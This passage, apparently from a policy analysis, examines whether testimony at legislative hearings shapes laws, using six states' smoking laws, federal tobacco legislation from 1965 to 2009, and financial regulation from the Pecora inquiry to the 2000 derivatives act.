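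Smoking laws suit this kind of comparison because many states took up the same question within about a decade, after the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 1992 that secondhand smoke causes cancer. Federal rules covered airplanes and federal offices but left most private workplaces to the states. Another advantage is that state hearings are often open to anyone who wants to testify, so a chair has less control over the witness list than in Congress.

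### More people in the fight

The studies build on an idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that if Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes whatever Harry does. The side winning a private dispute therefore wants to keep it private, and the losing side has reason to appeal to the government. Ideas such as free enterprise and privacy help keep a conflict small, while ideas such as justice and equal protection draw more people in. Schattschneider developed the argument in a 1960 book, *The Semisovereign People*.

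On this view, when only industry witnesses testify at a hearing, the conflict has stayed small. Apollonio and colleagues drew three predictions from this idea. Stronger smoking laws should go with more outside participants, meaning non-legislators who gave spoken or written testimony, and with less ideological argument. Within the ideological argument, stronger laws should go with more appeals to public health or nonsmokers' rights and fewer to free enterprise or smokers' rights.

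### Coding the testimony

The researchers transcribed audiotapes of committee hearings and floor debates and collected written testimony, amendments and every version of each bill. They recorded each participant's affiliation and position, then sorted the arguments into four types: science and health, economics, ideology, and government procedure. The smallest unit they coded was a sentence, and one sentence could count under more than one type. If a witness said that a survey showed 80 percent of Oregonians supported the bill, the coders marked it as scientific because it cited a statistic and as ideological because it appealed to voters' wishes. They coded 2,752 arguments across the six states.

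The study could include only states whose legislatures had kept their tapes. Apollonio and Bero found eleven states that had adopted or amended smoking laws between 1992 and 2002 and could get records for five. Six other states had considered bills that failed, but only North Dakota had the records. The sample includes nearly half of the successes but only a sixth of the failures, although bills most often fail.

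### Scoring the laws

The scores adapt a rating that the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, began to develop in 1995. *Measuring Policy and Legislative Changes* (Chriqui, Frosh and colleagues, 2006) describes the original, which rates laws on seven types of places, such as private workplaces, schools and restaurants, and on penalties and enforcement. Meeting the target for any of these nine items earns 4 points, and six items offer a bonus point, so the maximum is 42.

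Apollonio and Bero reached the same maximum differently. They rated eight places by splitting bars from restaurants, and gave up to 5 points each for penalties and enforcement. A place got:

- 4 points if it was smoke-free
- 3 if people could smoke only in enclosed, separately ventilated areas
- 2 if the smoking areas were separate or enclosed
- 1 if the law required only smoking sections or allowed exemptions
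- 0 if there were no restrictions

A place lost 2 points if the state law blocked stricter local rules for it, but its score could not fall below zero. A place that was already smoke-free lost nothing, since a city could hardly be stricter.

That exception can double a state's score. Suppose a state bans smoking in government offices, private workplaces and schools, does nothing else, and stops cities from going further. Under the National Cancer Institute's rating, it earns 12 points and then loses 6, leaving it with 6. Under Apollonio and Bero's version, it keeps all 12. The committee that designed the original knew the deduction was heavy, but wanted to record exactly which parts of a law preempted local rules.

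There is some evidence that the original rating reflects how well workers are protected from smoke. *Strength of clean indoor air laws and smoking related outcomes* (McMullen, Brownson and colleagues) reports that states with higher scores had a larger share of indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces, after allowing for local rules, poverty and cigarette taxes. The results were very similar with and without the preemption deduction. The case for the deduction comes from *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, which reports that smoke-free workplaces were less common in states with preemption, although the adjusted difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

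### Six states compared

On the 12-point scale set out at the beginning, a strong law needs two-thirds of the points. Here that means 28 of 42, which only Utah reached.

| State | Score (of 42) | Outcome | Outside participants | Supporters, as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 33 | Strong law | 67 | 49% |
| South Dakota | 17 | Weak law | 28 | 64% |
| Florida | 14 | Weak law | 42 | 59% |
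| Oregon | 12 | Weak law | 28 | 63% |
| Louisiana | 4 | Weak law | 3 | 0% |
| North Dakota | 0 | No law | 12 | 67% |

None of the six states restricted smoking in bars. Utah's law, passed in 1994, banned smoking in restaurants and most other workplaces and required private employers to separate smokers from nonsmokers. Oregon's law required separate sections in workplaces and larger restaurants. Most of the debate there concerned preemption, because many counties were considering stricter rules. By blocking those rules, the weak state law could have left the counties' residents worse off than no state law.

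The balance of witnesses did not predict the strength of the law. In Utah, 20 participants supported smoking restrictions and 21 opposed them, yet the state passed the strongest law. In North Dakota, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one, but the bill failed.

Industry's share of the witnesses did not do much to predict a law's strength either. Tobacco and other business interests made up 33 percent of participants in North Dakota, the lowest share, and 43 percent in South Dakota, the highest, yet South Dakota passed the second-strongest law. Witnesses' affiliations did usually match their positions. All seven tobacco representatives opposed the restrictions, as did 49 of the 59 other business representatives who took a side, while all 43 speakers for health and similar groups supported them. Miscategorized witnesses alone therefore don't explain the weak link between industry's share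 and the strength of the law.

The prediction about the number of participants held up better. Apollonio and colleagues found that the number rose with the strength of the law in every state but Florida, where the debate had run for years longer than elsewhere. The other two predictions held up less well. Ideological arguments made up 16 percent of the total in Utah and 57 percent in North Dakota, which fits the prediction, but Louisiana didn't follow the pattern. Appeals to the public interest had no clear link to strength, and they made up a larger share of the debate in North Dakota than in Utah or South Dakota.

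### What six cases can show

Neither study gives a correlation for participants or for the supporters' share, but both follow from the table. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. To find it, take each state's distance from the average score and its distance from the average number of participants, multiply the two, and add up the results. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances:

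1,223 / √(667.3 × 2,574) ≈ 0.93.

The same calculation for the supporters' share gives

260.3 / √(667.3 × 3,235.3) ≈ 0.18.

At face value, these figures suggest that the number of people who testified mattered a great deal and that the balance between the sides hardly mattered. The next table shows how much each figure depends on a single state.

| States included | Score and participants | Score and supporters' share |
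|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Without Utah | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Without North Dakota | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Without Louisiana | 0.94 | −0.92 |

The link with participants holds after each change. The link with the supporters' share is too unreliable to use, because without Louisiana it becomes a strong negative correlation, as if support at hearings weakened laws. Louisiana's share of zero also rests on one person, the only one of its three outside participants who took a side.

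Even the more stable figure is weak evidence. With six cases, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, and that assumes a random sample, which these states were not. Six cases are also too few to adjust for differences in political culture, legislature size or the strength of the tobacco lobby.

North Dakota's score of 0 can also mislead, because it treats the state as if it had no smoking law. Apollonio and Bero gave the state no points because its bill failed, but its existing law stayed in force and scored 9, more than twice as much as Louisiana's new law. Replacing the 0 with a 9 raises the correlation with the supporters' share from 0.18 to 0.32 and barely changes the correlation with participants.

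The choice of rating matters more. The National Cancer Institute's *Evaluating ASSIST* (2006) gives each state's score under the original system, with the full preemption deduction and a small credit for local rules. In 1998, Utah had 14 points, Louisiana about 8 and Florida 7. North Dakota, which had passed nothing new, also had 14. On that rating, Louisiana, with three hearing participants, scored higher than Florida, with 42. Part of the difference between the ratings may arise because the original adds up all of a state's smoking laws, while Apollonio and Bero scored each piece of legislation. The Institute's table can't be used to rerun the full comparison because it ends before South Dakota and Oregon passed their laws.

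### Arguments about science

The main finding of the 2009 study was that states passed stronger laws where science and health made up a larger share of the arguments (correlation 0.921, p < 0.01). Among outside participants, the scientific share of arguments ranged from 0 to 62 percent.

This could be the information route, in which testimony teaches legislators about a subject and they write a better law. But the measure counts arguments on both sides. A doctor who cited studies of lung cancer added to the scientific share, and so did an opponent who called the same studies unsound. Legislators can't have learned much from the discussion, since Apollonio and Bero say it was rarely sophisticated and many speakers did little more than mention that studies existed.

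Much of the scientific argument in hearings on state agency rules can come from industry. *Science in regulatory policy making* (Bero, Montini and colleagues, 2001) studied comments on workplace smoking rules in Maryland and Washington State. Opponents of the rules used scientific arguments more often than supporters did, although the difference was statistically significant only in Washington. Supporters stressed the amount of evidence, while opponents attacked its quality. Both states adopted a rule even though the cigarette company Philip Morris sent them more than 40 binders of duplicate material, 15,429 pages in all.

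Apollonio and Bero suggest that a law is more likely to pass once participants in the hearings tacitly agree that evidence should settle the question. But that agreement could also come after legislators have decided to pass the law. Legislators who already intend to restrict smoking have reason to discuss exposure and disease, while undecided legislators may still be arguing about whether the government should act at all. North Dakota's debate was largely about whether businesses could provide smoke-free workplaces without a law.

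### Amendments from the witness table

Every amendment the researchers found would have weakened a bill, and many followed testimony from tobacco or other business representatives. The transcripts show how this happened in two states.

In Louisiana, a lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade group, sat with the legislators in committee and rewrote each bill. At a 1992 hearing, the lobbyist, Jo Wood, named the page and the words to delete. When Senator Landry asked which line, Wood gave the line numbers and explained that the only requirement left in that part would be signs marking areas where an employer had banned smoking. Landry replied, "Okay." At a 1993 hearing, a colleague asked Landry whether smoking should be allowed in certain rooms. Landry said yes, Wood specified "the gaming area", and Landry repeated the phrase.

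The original proposal would have ended workplace smoking. The final law required businesses to post a smoking policy and stopped cities from passing anything stricter. Wood seldom had to argue for the changes. When legislators asked for a reason, Wood usually answered that it was "fair" to let people smoke at work.

No hearing in either study was friendlier in tone to an industry. The witness mix is harder to classify. A count by affiliation would put industry at one-third, the same share as in North Dakota, but the other two participants were legislative staff who took no position, so the industry witness was the only one who did.

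A new state law repealed the preemption clause in 2006. According to Wakefield and Glantz (2022), in *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana*, health groups accepted exemptions for bars and casinos in that law to avoid political resistance, then turned to the cities and won 30 local smoke-free laws between 2011 and 2021. Local governments could pass such laws for only part of the period since Wood's amendments, so a score that ignored preemption would have understated the tobacco industry's gains.

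Florida's 1985 hearing was more of a negotiation. Senators were deciding how large a restaurant had to be for the smoking rules to apply. The Florida Restaurant Association's representative had asked for a 150-seat minimum, because many owners already built to that size to qualify for a liquor license. When senators mentioned substitutes of 75 and 100, the representative said the restaurants could "live with 75". A representative of the beverage dealers then asked to exclude cocktail lounges. Senator Malchon said, "Take the bars out," and the witness thanked the senator.

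In this example of the consent route, the industry said what it could accept and the committee wrote it into the bill. The testimony came before the change, unlike in the nuclear waste case, where the hearing took place three months after the committee had changed the bill. That order also supports an effect of testimony, though the senators and lobbyists may have settled some of this privately beforehand, and the public record would not show it.

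The bargain didn't last, and by 1992 Florida's threshold was 50 seats, although the exemption for bars remained. Apollonio and Bero note that attempts to weaken bills in committee were less successful where public health representatives were more visible, including in Florida's later hearings. That fits Schattschneider's argument better than the raw number of participants does, because a lobbyist has more trouble dictating an amendment when someone in the room is ready to object.

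### Who wanted the law first

Apollonio and colleagues raise the main objection to their own finding. Legislators who already supported a strong law may also have been more willing to hear testimony, because they correctly judged that the public wanted one. A large number of participants would then be a sign that a strong law was coming rather than a cause of it, which is the same selection effect that arises with the balance of witnesses.

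Utah, the state that contributes most to the correlation, fits this explanation well. In 1993 its legislature set up a task force, mostly legislators, to study secondhand smoke. The task force asked many sources for evidence, and the researchers counted the letters and testimony it received along with the later hearings. The task force then recommended tighter restrictions, which the legislature passed in its next session. Utah is also largely Mormon and, according to Apollonio and colleagues, more willing than many western states to legislate on social issues. The legislature might have passed a similar law after a much shorter hearing.

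Legislators also participated more in the four states with the highest scores, where between 34 and 43 percent of them spoke, compared with 17 percent in North Dakota and 8 percent in Louisiana. Outsiders had less reason to come to a debate that few legislators had joined.

The two Dakotas are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they have similar political cultures and considered bills at about the same time. South Dakota heard from 28 outsiders, including lobbyists for two cigarette companies, and passed a law. North Dakota heard from 12 and passed nothing. But South Dakota's law allowed smoking in restaurants that served alcohol and blocked stricter local rules, while North Dakota's bills would have banned smoking in all restaurants and let local governments go further. North Dakota's bills may have failed because they were stricter, not because fewer people came to support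 them.

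## Federal tobacco hearings and laws, 1964 to 2009

Congress dealt with the tobacco industry at friendly and hostile hearings for more than four decades, and the same chairman led the hostile ones twice. In the earliest confrontation, in the late 1950s, the House Government Operations Committee held hearings and accused cigarette makers of advertising filters deceptively, as Time's *Unfiltered Filters* reported. But according to Mother Jones' *Tobacco Wars* (1996), the House refused to hold a hearing on a bill against such advertising, took away the sponsor's subcommittee chairmanship, and dissolved the subcommittee.

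### The warning label of 1965

On January 11, 1964, a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then ordered warnings on cigarette packages and in advertisements, to take effect in 1965. Its suggested wording included "It May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". Until then, the industry had gained whenever Congress did nothing, but now companies would have to print the FTC's warning unless Congress passed a law.

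The House Commerce Committee opened five days of hearings on June 23, the day the FTC issued its rule. Witnesses came from the government, health organizations, the medical profession and the tobacco industry, according to *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*, a Congressional Research Service history (Klebe, 1979). The advertising magazine Sponsor reported in *The Week in Washington* (1964) that the industry had found most committee members "sympathetic", although two of them warned industry witnesses not to deny the health problem completely.

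The cigarette industry also had support from outside the cigarette companies. A Richmond newspaper executive with a background in statistics joked that, if the government's figures were right, smoking a pipe was safe but giving it up was dangerous. The U.S. House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising* (1964) includes a written statement from television's advertising bureau, whose members stood to lose perhaps $130 million a year. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, the industry also presented physicians who said there was no real evidence that smoking was harmful. Friendly members tried to discredit the Surgeon General and other health witnesses.

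The first result was a delay, because the committee's chairman, Oren Harris, asked the FTC to postpone its rule and the FTC agreed. This gave the industry time to follow the plan of its lobbyist, former senator Earle Clements. According to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*, Clements considered a label unavoidable and urged the companies to seek a mild one from Congress, where they had more influence than at the FTC.

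The cigarette industry publicly opposed any law. In March 1965 Bowman Gray, chairman of R. J. Reynolds, told the Senate Commerce Committee that no government action was necessary, in testimony excerpted by the Cry Wolf Project. But he also said that if there had to be a caution, its wording should reflect the lack of definitive evidence.

The final label's warning that smoking "May Be Hazardous to Your Health" was probably not a concession to Gray. The committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, had used almost the same phrase when he introduced the bill in January, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Cigarette Labeling*. The bill also already contained preemption.

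| | Magnuson's bill, January 1965 | Senate committee's version, May 1965 | Law, July 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Warning: Continual Cigarette Smoking May be Hazardous to Your Health" | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" | Same as the committee's |
| Tar and nicotine figures on packages | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Other health warnings on packages | Barred | Barred | Barred |
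| Health warnings in advertisements | Barred | Barred for three years | Barred until July 1969 |

After the hearing, the committee weakened the bill in some ways and strengthened it in others. It replaced "Warning" with the milder "Caution" and removed the tar and nicotine figures. But it also dropped "Continual", which extended the warning to occasional smokers, and made the ban on advertising warnings temporary. The House wanted a permanent ban, and the two chambers compromised on four years. The Senate's $100,000 fine became $10,000, as in the House bill. Gray's testimony may have reassured members who already preferred a mild label, but it didn't supply the main terms.

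Several members wrote to President Johnson urging him to veto the bill because it protected "only the cigarette industry". Johnson signed it anyway. Two years later, the FTC reported "virtually no evidence" that the label had had any significant effect. Smokers might not have been better off without the law, though. The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) explicitly leaves open whether the FTC had the power to require warnings, so the companies might have defeated the FTC's rule in court.

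### The broadcasting ban

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. This came to about one anti-smoking announcement for every three commercials, according to Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* (2009), and cigarette consumption per person fell in each of the four years the announcements ran. In early 1969, as the ban on agency action was about to expire, the FCC proposed to end broadcast cigarette advertising, and the FTC again proposed a warning that mentioned death.

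The House Commerce Committee held thirteen days of hearings that spring. SourceWatch's *Statement of Joseph F. Cullman, 3rd* shows that Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, testified for the Tobacco Institute. The committee's bill strengthened the package label, which would now mention lung cancer, but kept federal agencies from regulating cigarette advertising for another six years. The House passed the bill after rejecting amendments that would have let the agencies regulate the advertising.

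On July 22, Cullman told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would stop advertising on television and radio. In return, Brandt writes, Cullman asked for protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. The hearing then dealt more with this offer than with the House bill. The FTC's chairman promised to hold off on advertising warnings until 1971 if the commercials stopped.

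The resulting law, signed in April 1970, banned broadcast cigarette advertising from January 2, 1971. The new label carried the Surgeon General's determination that smoking was dangerous but listed no diseases. States and cities could no longer regulate cigarette advertising on health grounds, and the FTC had to wait until July 1971 to act on print advertisements.

Brandt argues the ban benefited the companies. It ended the anti-smoking announcements, saved the companies about $230 million a year in broadcasting costs, and made it harder for new competitors to introduce a brand. Stigler expected regulated industries to want this kind of barrier to entry. In *Compromise or Capitulation*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) call the deal a strategic error by the health advocates who supported it.

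That judgment may be too harsh on the advocates. The FCC was already preparing to ban the commercials, and a ban would probably have ended the free announcements too, since stations owed them only because they carried the commercials. The deal's lasting harm was its preemption clause. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the clause blocked some claims about inadequate warnings but not other claims, such as fraud, so Mother Jones overstates its effect in describing it as essentially preventing states from awarding damages in smokers' lawsuits.

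### A hostile hearing that produced a law

Fifteen years later, the smokeless tobacco industry had its own reason to want a federal law. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on snuff and chewing tobacco, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless...* (Kozlowski, 2018), a history based on industry documents and hearing transcripts. Many of the warnings mentioned addiction or nicotine.

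Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired a House health subcommittee, held a hearing in 1985 that prominently featured critics of the tobacco industry, including the mother of Sean Marsee, a snuff user who had died of tongue cancer at 19. A researcher testified that students thought smokeless tobacco was safe, citing a survey in which only 40 percent considered it harmful. Kozlowski checked the survey and found that 40 percent had called it "very harmful" and only 3 percent had called it harmless, which shows that an industry's critics can also mislead a committee.

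Waxman's bill called for three rotating warnings, one of them about addiction. In negotiations, "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes" replaced the addiction warning. The House approved the bill in February 1986, and the law banned broadcast advertising and overrode state package warnings. It was tougher than the industry's proposal of a single warning, but it left out the addiction warning, which tobacco companies most wanted to avoid.

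### The seven chief executives

Waxman's most famous hearing was about nicotine addiction. On April 14, 1994, Representative Ron Wyden asked each of seven tobacco company chiefs, who were testifying under oath, whether nicotine was addictive. All seven said they believed it was not. The tone was hostile, although every witness on the panel would be counted as industry by affiliation.

Congress passed no major law on the making or marketing of cigarettes for the next fifteen years. Republicans won the House that November, and Thomas Bliley became chairman of the Commerce Committee. He represented Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had a huge factory, and he ended the investigation. When Commissioner David Kessler of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to regulate tobacco in 1995, the new Speaker said Kessler must be "out of his mind", according to a House speech in the Congressional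 Record.

The FDA issued its rule in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000. One reason was that Congress had passed a series of weaker tobacco laws, starting with the 1965 label requirement, without giving the FDA authority over tobacco.

Events moved faster outside Congress. In May 1994, newspapers began to report on internal papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied while working for the company's lawyers. In one of them, from 1963, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive. Mississippi sued the industry that month to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and most other states eventually followed.

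Lawsuits worried investors too. When a federal appeals court threw out a huge class action by smokers in 1996, Philip Morris's market value rose by $5.4 billion in little more than an hour, according to The New York Review of Books.

In June 1997 the tobacco companies offered the states $368.5 billion over 25 years and agreed to some FDA regulation. In exchange they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, which only Congress could grant. Senator John McCain's Commerce Committee turned the deal into a stricter bill that would have cost the companies about $516 billion and given them much less protection.

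The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill. On June 17, 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed. Five months later, 46 states settled with the largest companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising and closed the Tobacco Institute. The settlement didn't give the FDA any power, because states can't expand a federal agency's authority.

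The 1994 hearing probably helped the lawsuits, but it didn't start them. Williams had copied the papers years earlier, lawyers in Mississippi had discussed a suit in 1993, and Kessler had raised the possibility of regulating cigarettes two months before the executives testified. The hearing added sworn denials on national television, which the company's papers contradicted within weeks. The effects of the denials and the documents would be hard to separate, since each made the other more newsworthy.

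### The 2009 law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco, passed in June 2009. Waxman sponsored the House bill. Philip Morris supported it, while its main rivals opposed it, calling it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris' leading brand.

Glantz and colleagues trace the bargain to the failed 1997 deal and say that health groups and Philip Morris had settled the basic terms several years before 2009. A 2004 Congressional Research Service report already summarizes a bill with the same title as the 2009 law. The tone of hearings in the last few years before the law passed is therefore unlikely to explain its main provisions.

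The 2009 law lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products and restrict their marketing. It bans many flavors, requires FDA review of new products, and calls for large picture warnings. It also lets states and localities limit cigarette advertising, which federal law had barred. But the FDA can't ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine. The flavor ban exempts menthol, although the agency can act on menthol later. Products on the market by February 15, 2007, don't need review.

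Critics thought these terms protected Philip Morris, the market leader. Stanton Glantz, who had helped publish the Brown & Williamson papers, and his colleagues argue that even a perfect law would benefit the company because regulation tends to preserve the status quo. They cite a 1998 company paper describing a scenario in which the government would inform smokers of the risks, which might shift legal responsibility away from manufacturers. They also object to the three nonvoting seats for tobacco manufacturers and growers on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, and to requirements they expect companies to exploit in lawsuits, such as one that the FDA consider whether a new rule would create demand for smuggled cigarettes.

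Supporters, including most of the large health organizations, saw a real gain in an agency's new power to order companies to change what was in a cigarette. They also believed that no bill could pass without a compromise with industry. Glantz and colleagues reply that the terms dated from when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that the 2008 election had made a better law possible.

Settling this requires knowing whether a stricter bill would have won 60 votes in the Senate. The 2009 bill won 79, which suggests there was some room to make it tougher. But the McCain bill failed when the industry united against it, which suggests a stricter bill might have failed too, though the McCain bill was before a Republican Senate.

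Later events partly support both sides. Companies sued over the picture warnings, and courts struck down two sets of them, according to Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024) in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*. In 2023 the FDA was still appealing the second ruling, and cigarette packages still carried warnings last updated in 1985. But Congress also built on the law in 2022, when it extended the FDA's authority to synthetic nicotine, which some companies had used to avoid regulation.

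### Scoring the laws

The table applies the four-part scale to the 1965 and 2009 laws, with the 1970 broadcasting ban for comparison.

| Part (0 to 3 points) | 1965 label law | 1970 broadcasting ban | 2009 FDA law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3: all cigarettes sold in the US | 3: all cigarettes | 3: cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, with power to add other products |
| Duties | 1: a printed warning | 3: a ban on broadcast advertising | 3: product standards and review of new products |
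| Enforcement | 1: fines up to $10,000 | 1: the same fines | 2: larger fines from an agency |
| Preemption | 1: blocks state warnings but not other limits on advertising | 0: blocks all state health rules on cigarette advertising | 2: blocks state product standards but allows limits on sales and most advertising |
| Total (of 12) | 6: weak | 7: weak | 10: strong |

The 1965 law fails on both duties and enforcement, so it would be weak even if it received all 3 points for preemption. Its text bars only requirements for health statements, although Glantz and colleagues write that it preempted any controls on cigarette advertising. The broader restriction came in 1970.

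A critic could score the 2009 law lower, reducing coverage to 2 because existing products are exempt from approval, and preemption to 1 because of the ban on state product standards. The total would then be 8, just enough for a strong law. The critics' main complaint is about which company gains, which the scale doesn't measure. The 1970 law has a similar problem, since it gets full marks for duties even though the companies offered to stop the advertising themselves.

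### Which routes fit

Consent fits the 1965 law, although the bargaining took place mostly out of public view. Gray opposed every bill while the industry's lobbyist sought a mild one, so a researcher who looked only for companies endorsing the bill at a hearing would have missed that consent. In 1969 Cullman made the offer openly. In 2009 consent came with exemptions and some preemption, as expected, but the law was still strong, so an industry's support for a bill is poor evidence that the bill is weak.

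In 1965, 1969 and 1986, the industry agreed to a law when it faced something worse, such as an FTC rule, an FCC ban or differing state warnings. This may explain why Waxman's two hostile hearings had such different results in Congress. In 1985 the companies needed him to override the states, but in 1994 they could block a bill and wait for a friendlier majority.

The tobacco industry's consent isn't always necessary, either. Glantz and colleagues point out that Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on most others in 1989, despite the industry's vehement opposition. They call this the one clear public health victory over tobacco in Congress.

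Waxman was still pursuing the tobacco issue fifteen years after the 1994 hearing, which suggests that he did not treat a public scolding as a substitute for a law. The hearing's influence is easier to see in the courts. A dataset that linked hearings only to federal statutes would record "no law" and omit the $206 billion settlement.

The friendly hearings of 1964 and 1965 may have mattered less than the events around them. The Surgeon General's report prompted the FTC's rule, which prompted the hearings and gave the industry a reason to accept a label. Party control can't explain the weakness of the early laws, because Democrats ran both chambers in 1965 and 1970, as they did in 2009. Many Democrats in the 1960s came from tobacco states, and a member's district was probably a better guide to their position on tobacco than their party.

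Party mattered more later. In 2004 the Senate approved FDA regulation by a wide margin, but House negotiators dropped it from the final bill. In 2008 the House passed it despite a veto threat from President George W. Bush. Philip Morris supported FDA regulation throughout, but the bill became law only after Democrats had won the White House and both chambers of Congress.

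## Financial regulation, from the Pecora hearings to cryptocurrency

Tobacco harmed people at a steady rate, so no sudden disaster set the timing of the tobacco hearings. In finance, hostile hearings and the strictest laws nearly always follow a crash, which may explain both. Voters' anger over the crash may lead members of Congress to attack financiers in public and also to pass a strict law. If this crisis argument is right, equally bad crashes should lead to equally strict laws, however harsh or gentle the hearings were.

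### The Pecora inquiry, 1932 to 1934

More than two years after the crash of October 1929, President Herbert Hoover pushed for a Senate investigation of the stock market because speculators were said to be planning a raid on share prices, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Pecora and the Public*. The first witness, Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution". The investigation made little progress for eleven months, according to the U.S. Senate's history.

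After the Democrats won the White House and the Senate in November 1932, Peter Norbeck, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, decided to give the inquiry one last try (Kuttner 2026). Several lawyers turned down the job of chief counsel before Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, took it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1932 | Whitney testifies |
| January 25, 1933 | The Senate passes a banking bill by Senator Carter Glass, 54 to 9, and the House doesn't act on it |
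| February 1933 | Pecora questions the chairman of National City Bank, who resigns within days |
| March 1933 | President Franklin Roosevelt takes office and closes the country's banks for several days |
| May 1933 | The Senate passes a new version of Glass's bill while the banker J.P. Morgan Jr. is testifying, and Roosevelt signs the Securities Act |
| June 16, 1933 | Roosevelt signs the Banking Act, known as Glass-Steagall |
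| June 6, 1934 | Roosevelt signs the Securities Exchange Act |
| June 16, 1934 | The committee issues its final report |

The Securities Act made companies disclose their finances when they sold shares to the public. Glass-Steagall separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which sell securities. It also created federal deposit insurance. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets.

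Many writers credit Pecora with all three. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) credits the inquiry with laying "the factual foundation" for the reforms. An earlier Levin Center edition quotes a history of congressional investigations, according to which the hearings turned complicated economic problems into moral ones by producing "a string of villains." The historian Alan Brinkley, in *When Washington Took on Wall Street*, also links the exposure of the bankers to the new laws.

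The dates in the table fit this view of Glass-Steagall poorly, because the Senate had already voted to separate commercial and investment banks before Pecora questioned National City. *The Rise and Fall of Glass-Steagall* traces the law to Glass's campaign, which began almost as soon as the banking crisis did, and to the urgency created by the bank closures of 1933. It gives the hearings part of the credit for the separation. A VoxEU column is more skeptical of the hearings' role and describes the law as a trade. Glass wanted the separation, while Representative Henry Steagall would accept no bill without deposit insurance, which Glass and the administration feared would encourage reckless banking. According to the column, the public also wrongly took the hearings as proof that bankers had caused the Depression.

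The hearings may still have made the law stricter. The January 1933 bill gave banks five years to part with their securities businesses, while the June 1933 law gave them one. Both the National City hearings and the bank closures came between the two votes, so either could explain the change.

The argument that the Pecora hearings influenced legislation is stronger for the Securities Exchange Act. By 1934 the bank panic was over, the inquiry had been exposing market manipulation for a year, and Whitney was leading a campaign against the bill. His campaign got Congress to soften the first draft but didn't stop the bill from passing.

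The first year also counts against the simplest form of the crisis argument, because the Depression was already deep in 1932 and a year of weak hearings produced no law. The comparison is hard to interpret because the election changed the majority and the president at about the same time as the tone changed. But a Republican chairman hired Pecora, and the committee questioned National City while Republicans still ran the Senate. The tone therefore changed before the majority did, although after voters had clearly shown their anger.

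### Derivatives, 1998 to 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or an interest rate. Two parties can arrange one privately, or "over the counter", instead of trading it on an exchange. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges, asked in a paper whether these private contracts needed more rules. Many in the industry took the paper as a sign of coming regulation, as Senator Richard Lugar recalled in GlobalCapital's *The Merton Miller Group*.

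That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly failed, and fourteen financial firms put up about $3.6 billion to rescue it. Congress responded in October by limiting regulation, barring the CFTC from writing new rules on the contracts for several months.

Congress held hearings on a permanent law in 2000. The U.S. Senate transcript of a joint hearing on June 21 lists Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers, then Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve with officials from the CFTC and the SEC, then a panel from the futures exchanges and derivatives dealers. The witnesses were reasonably balanced between government and industry, but their positions were close to one-sided. Summers (2000), in *Testimony of Lawrence H. Summers on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act*, called the private market "a powerful symbol" of American innovation and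 praised the two chairmen for their leadership. Greenspan (2000), in *Testimony of Chairman Alan Greenspan*, said the Fed still believed such legislation was essential. A House Agriculture subcommittee heard a similar mix, plus an investment manager for colleges.

The tone in the House Banking Committee was more bored than friendly. John LaFalce, the senior Democrat, joked that he had cosponsored the "Over-the-Counter Insomnia Reduction Act" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000). Members have little to gain from attacking anyone when neither voters nor reporters are watching.

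The industry pressed for the bill openly. The Congressional Record (2000) reprints a letter of October 18 in which a coalition of commercial and investment banks urged the House to pass it, which the House did the next day by 377 to 4. An index to the Record lists another letter on the bill from Kenneth Lay of the energy trading company Enron. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, which by then had a new chairman, also strongly supported the legislation in a joint letter that the Record printed in January 2001.

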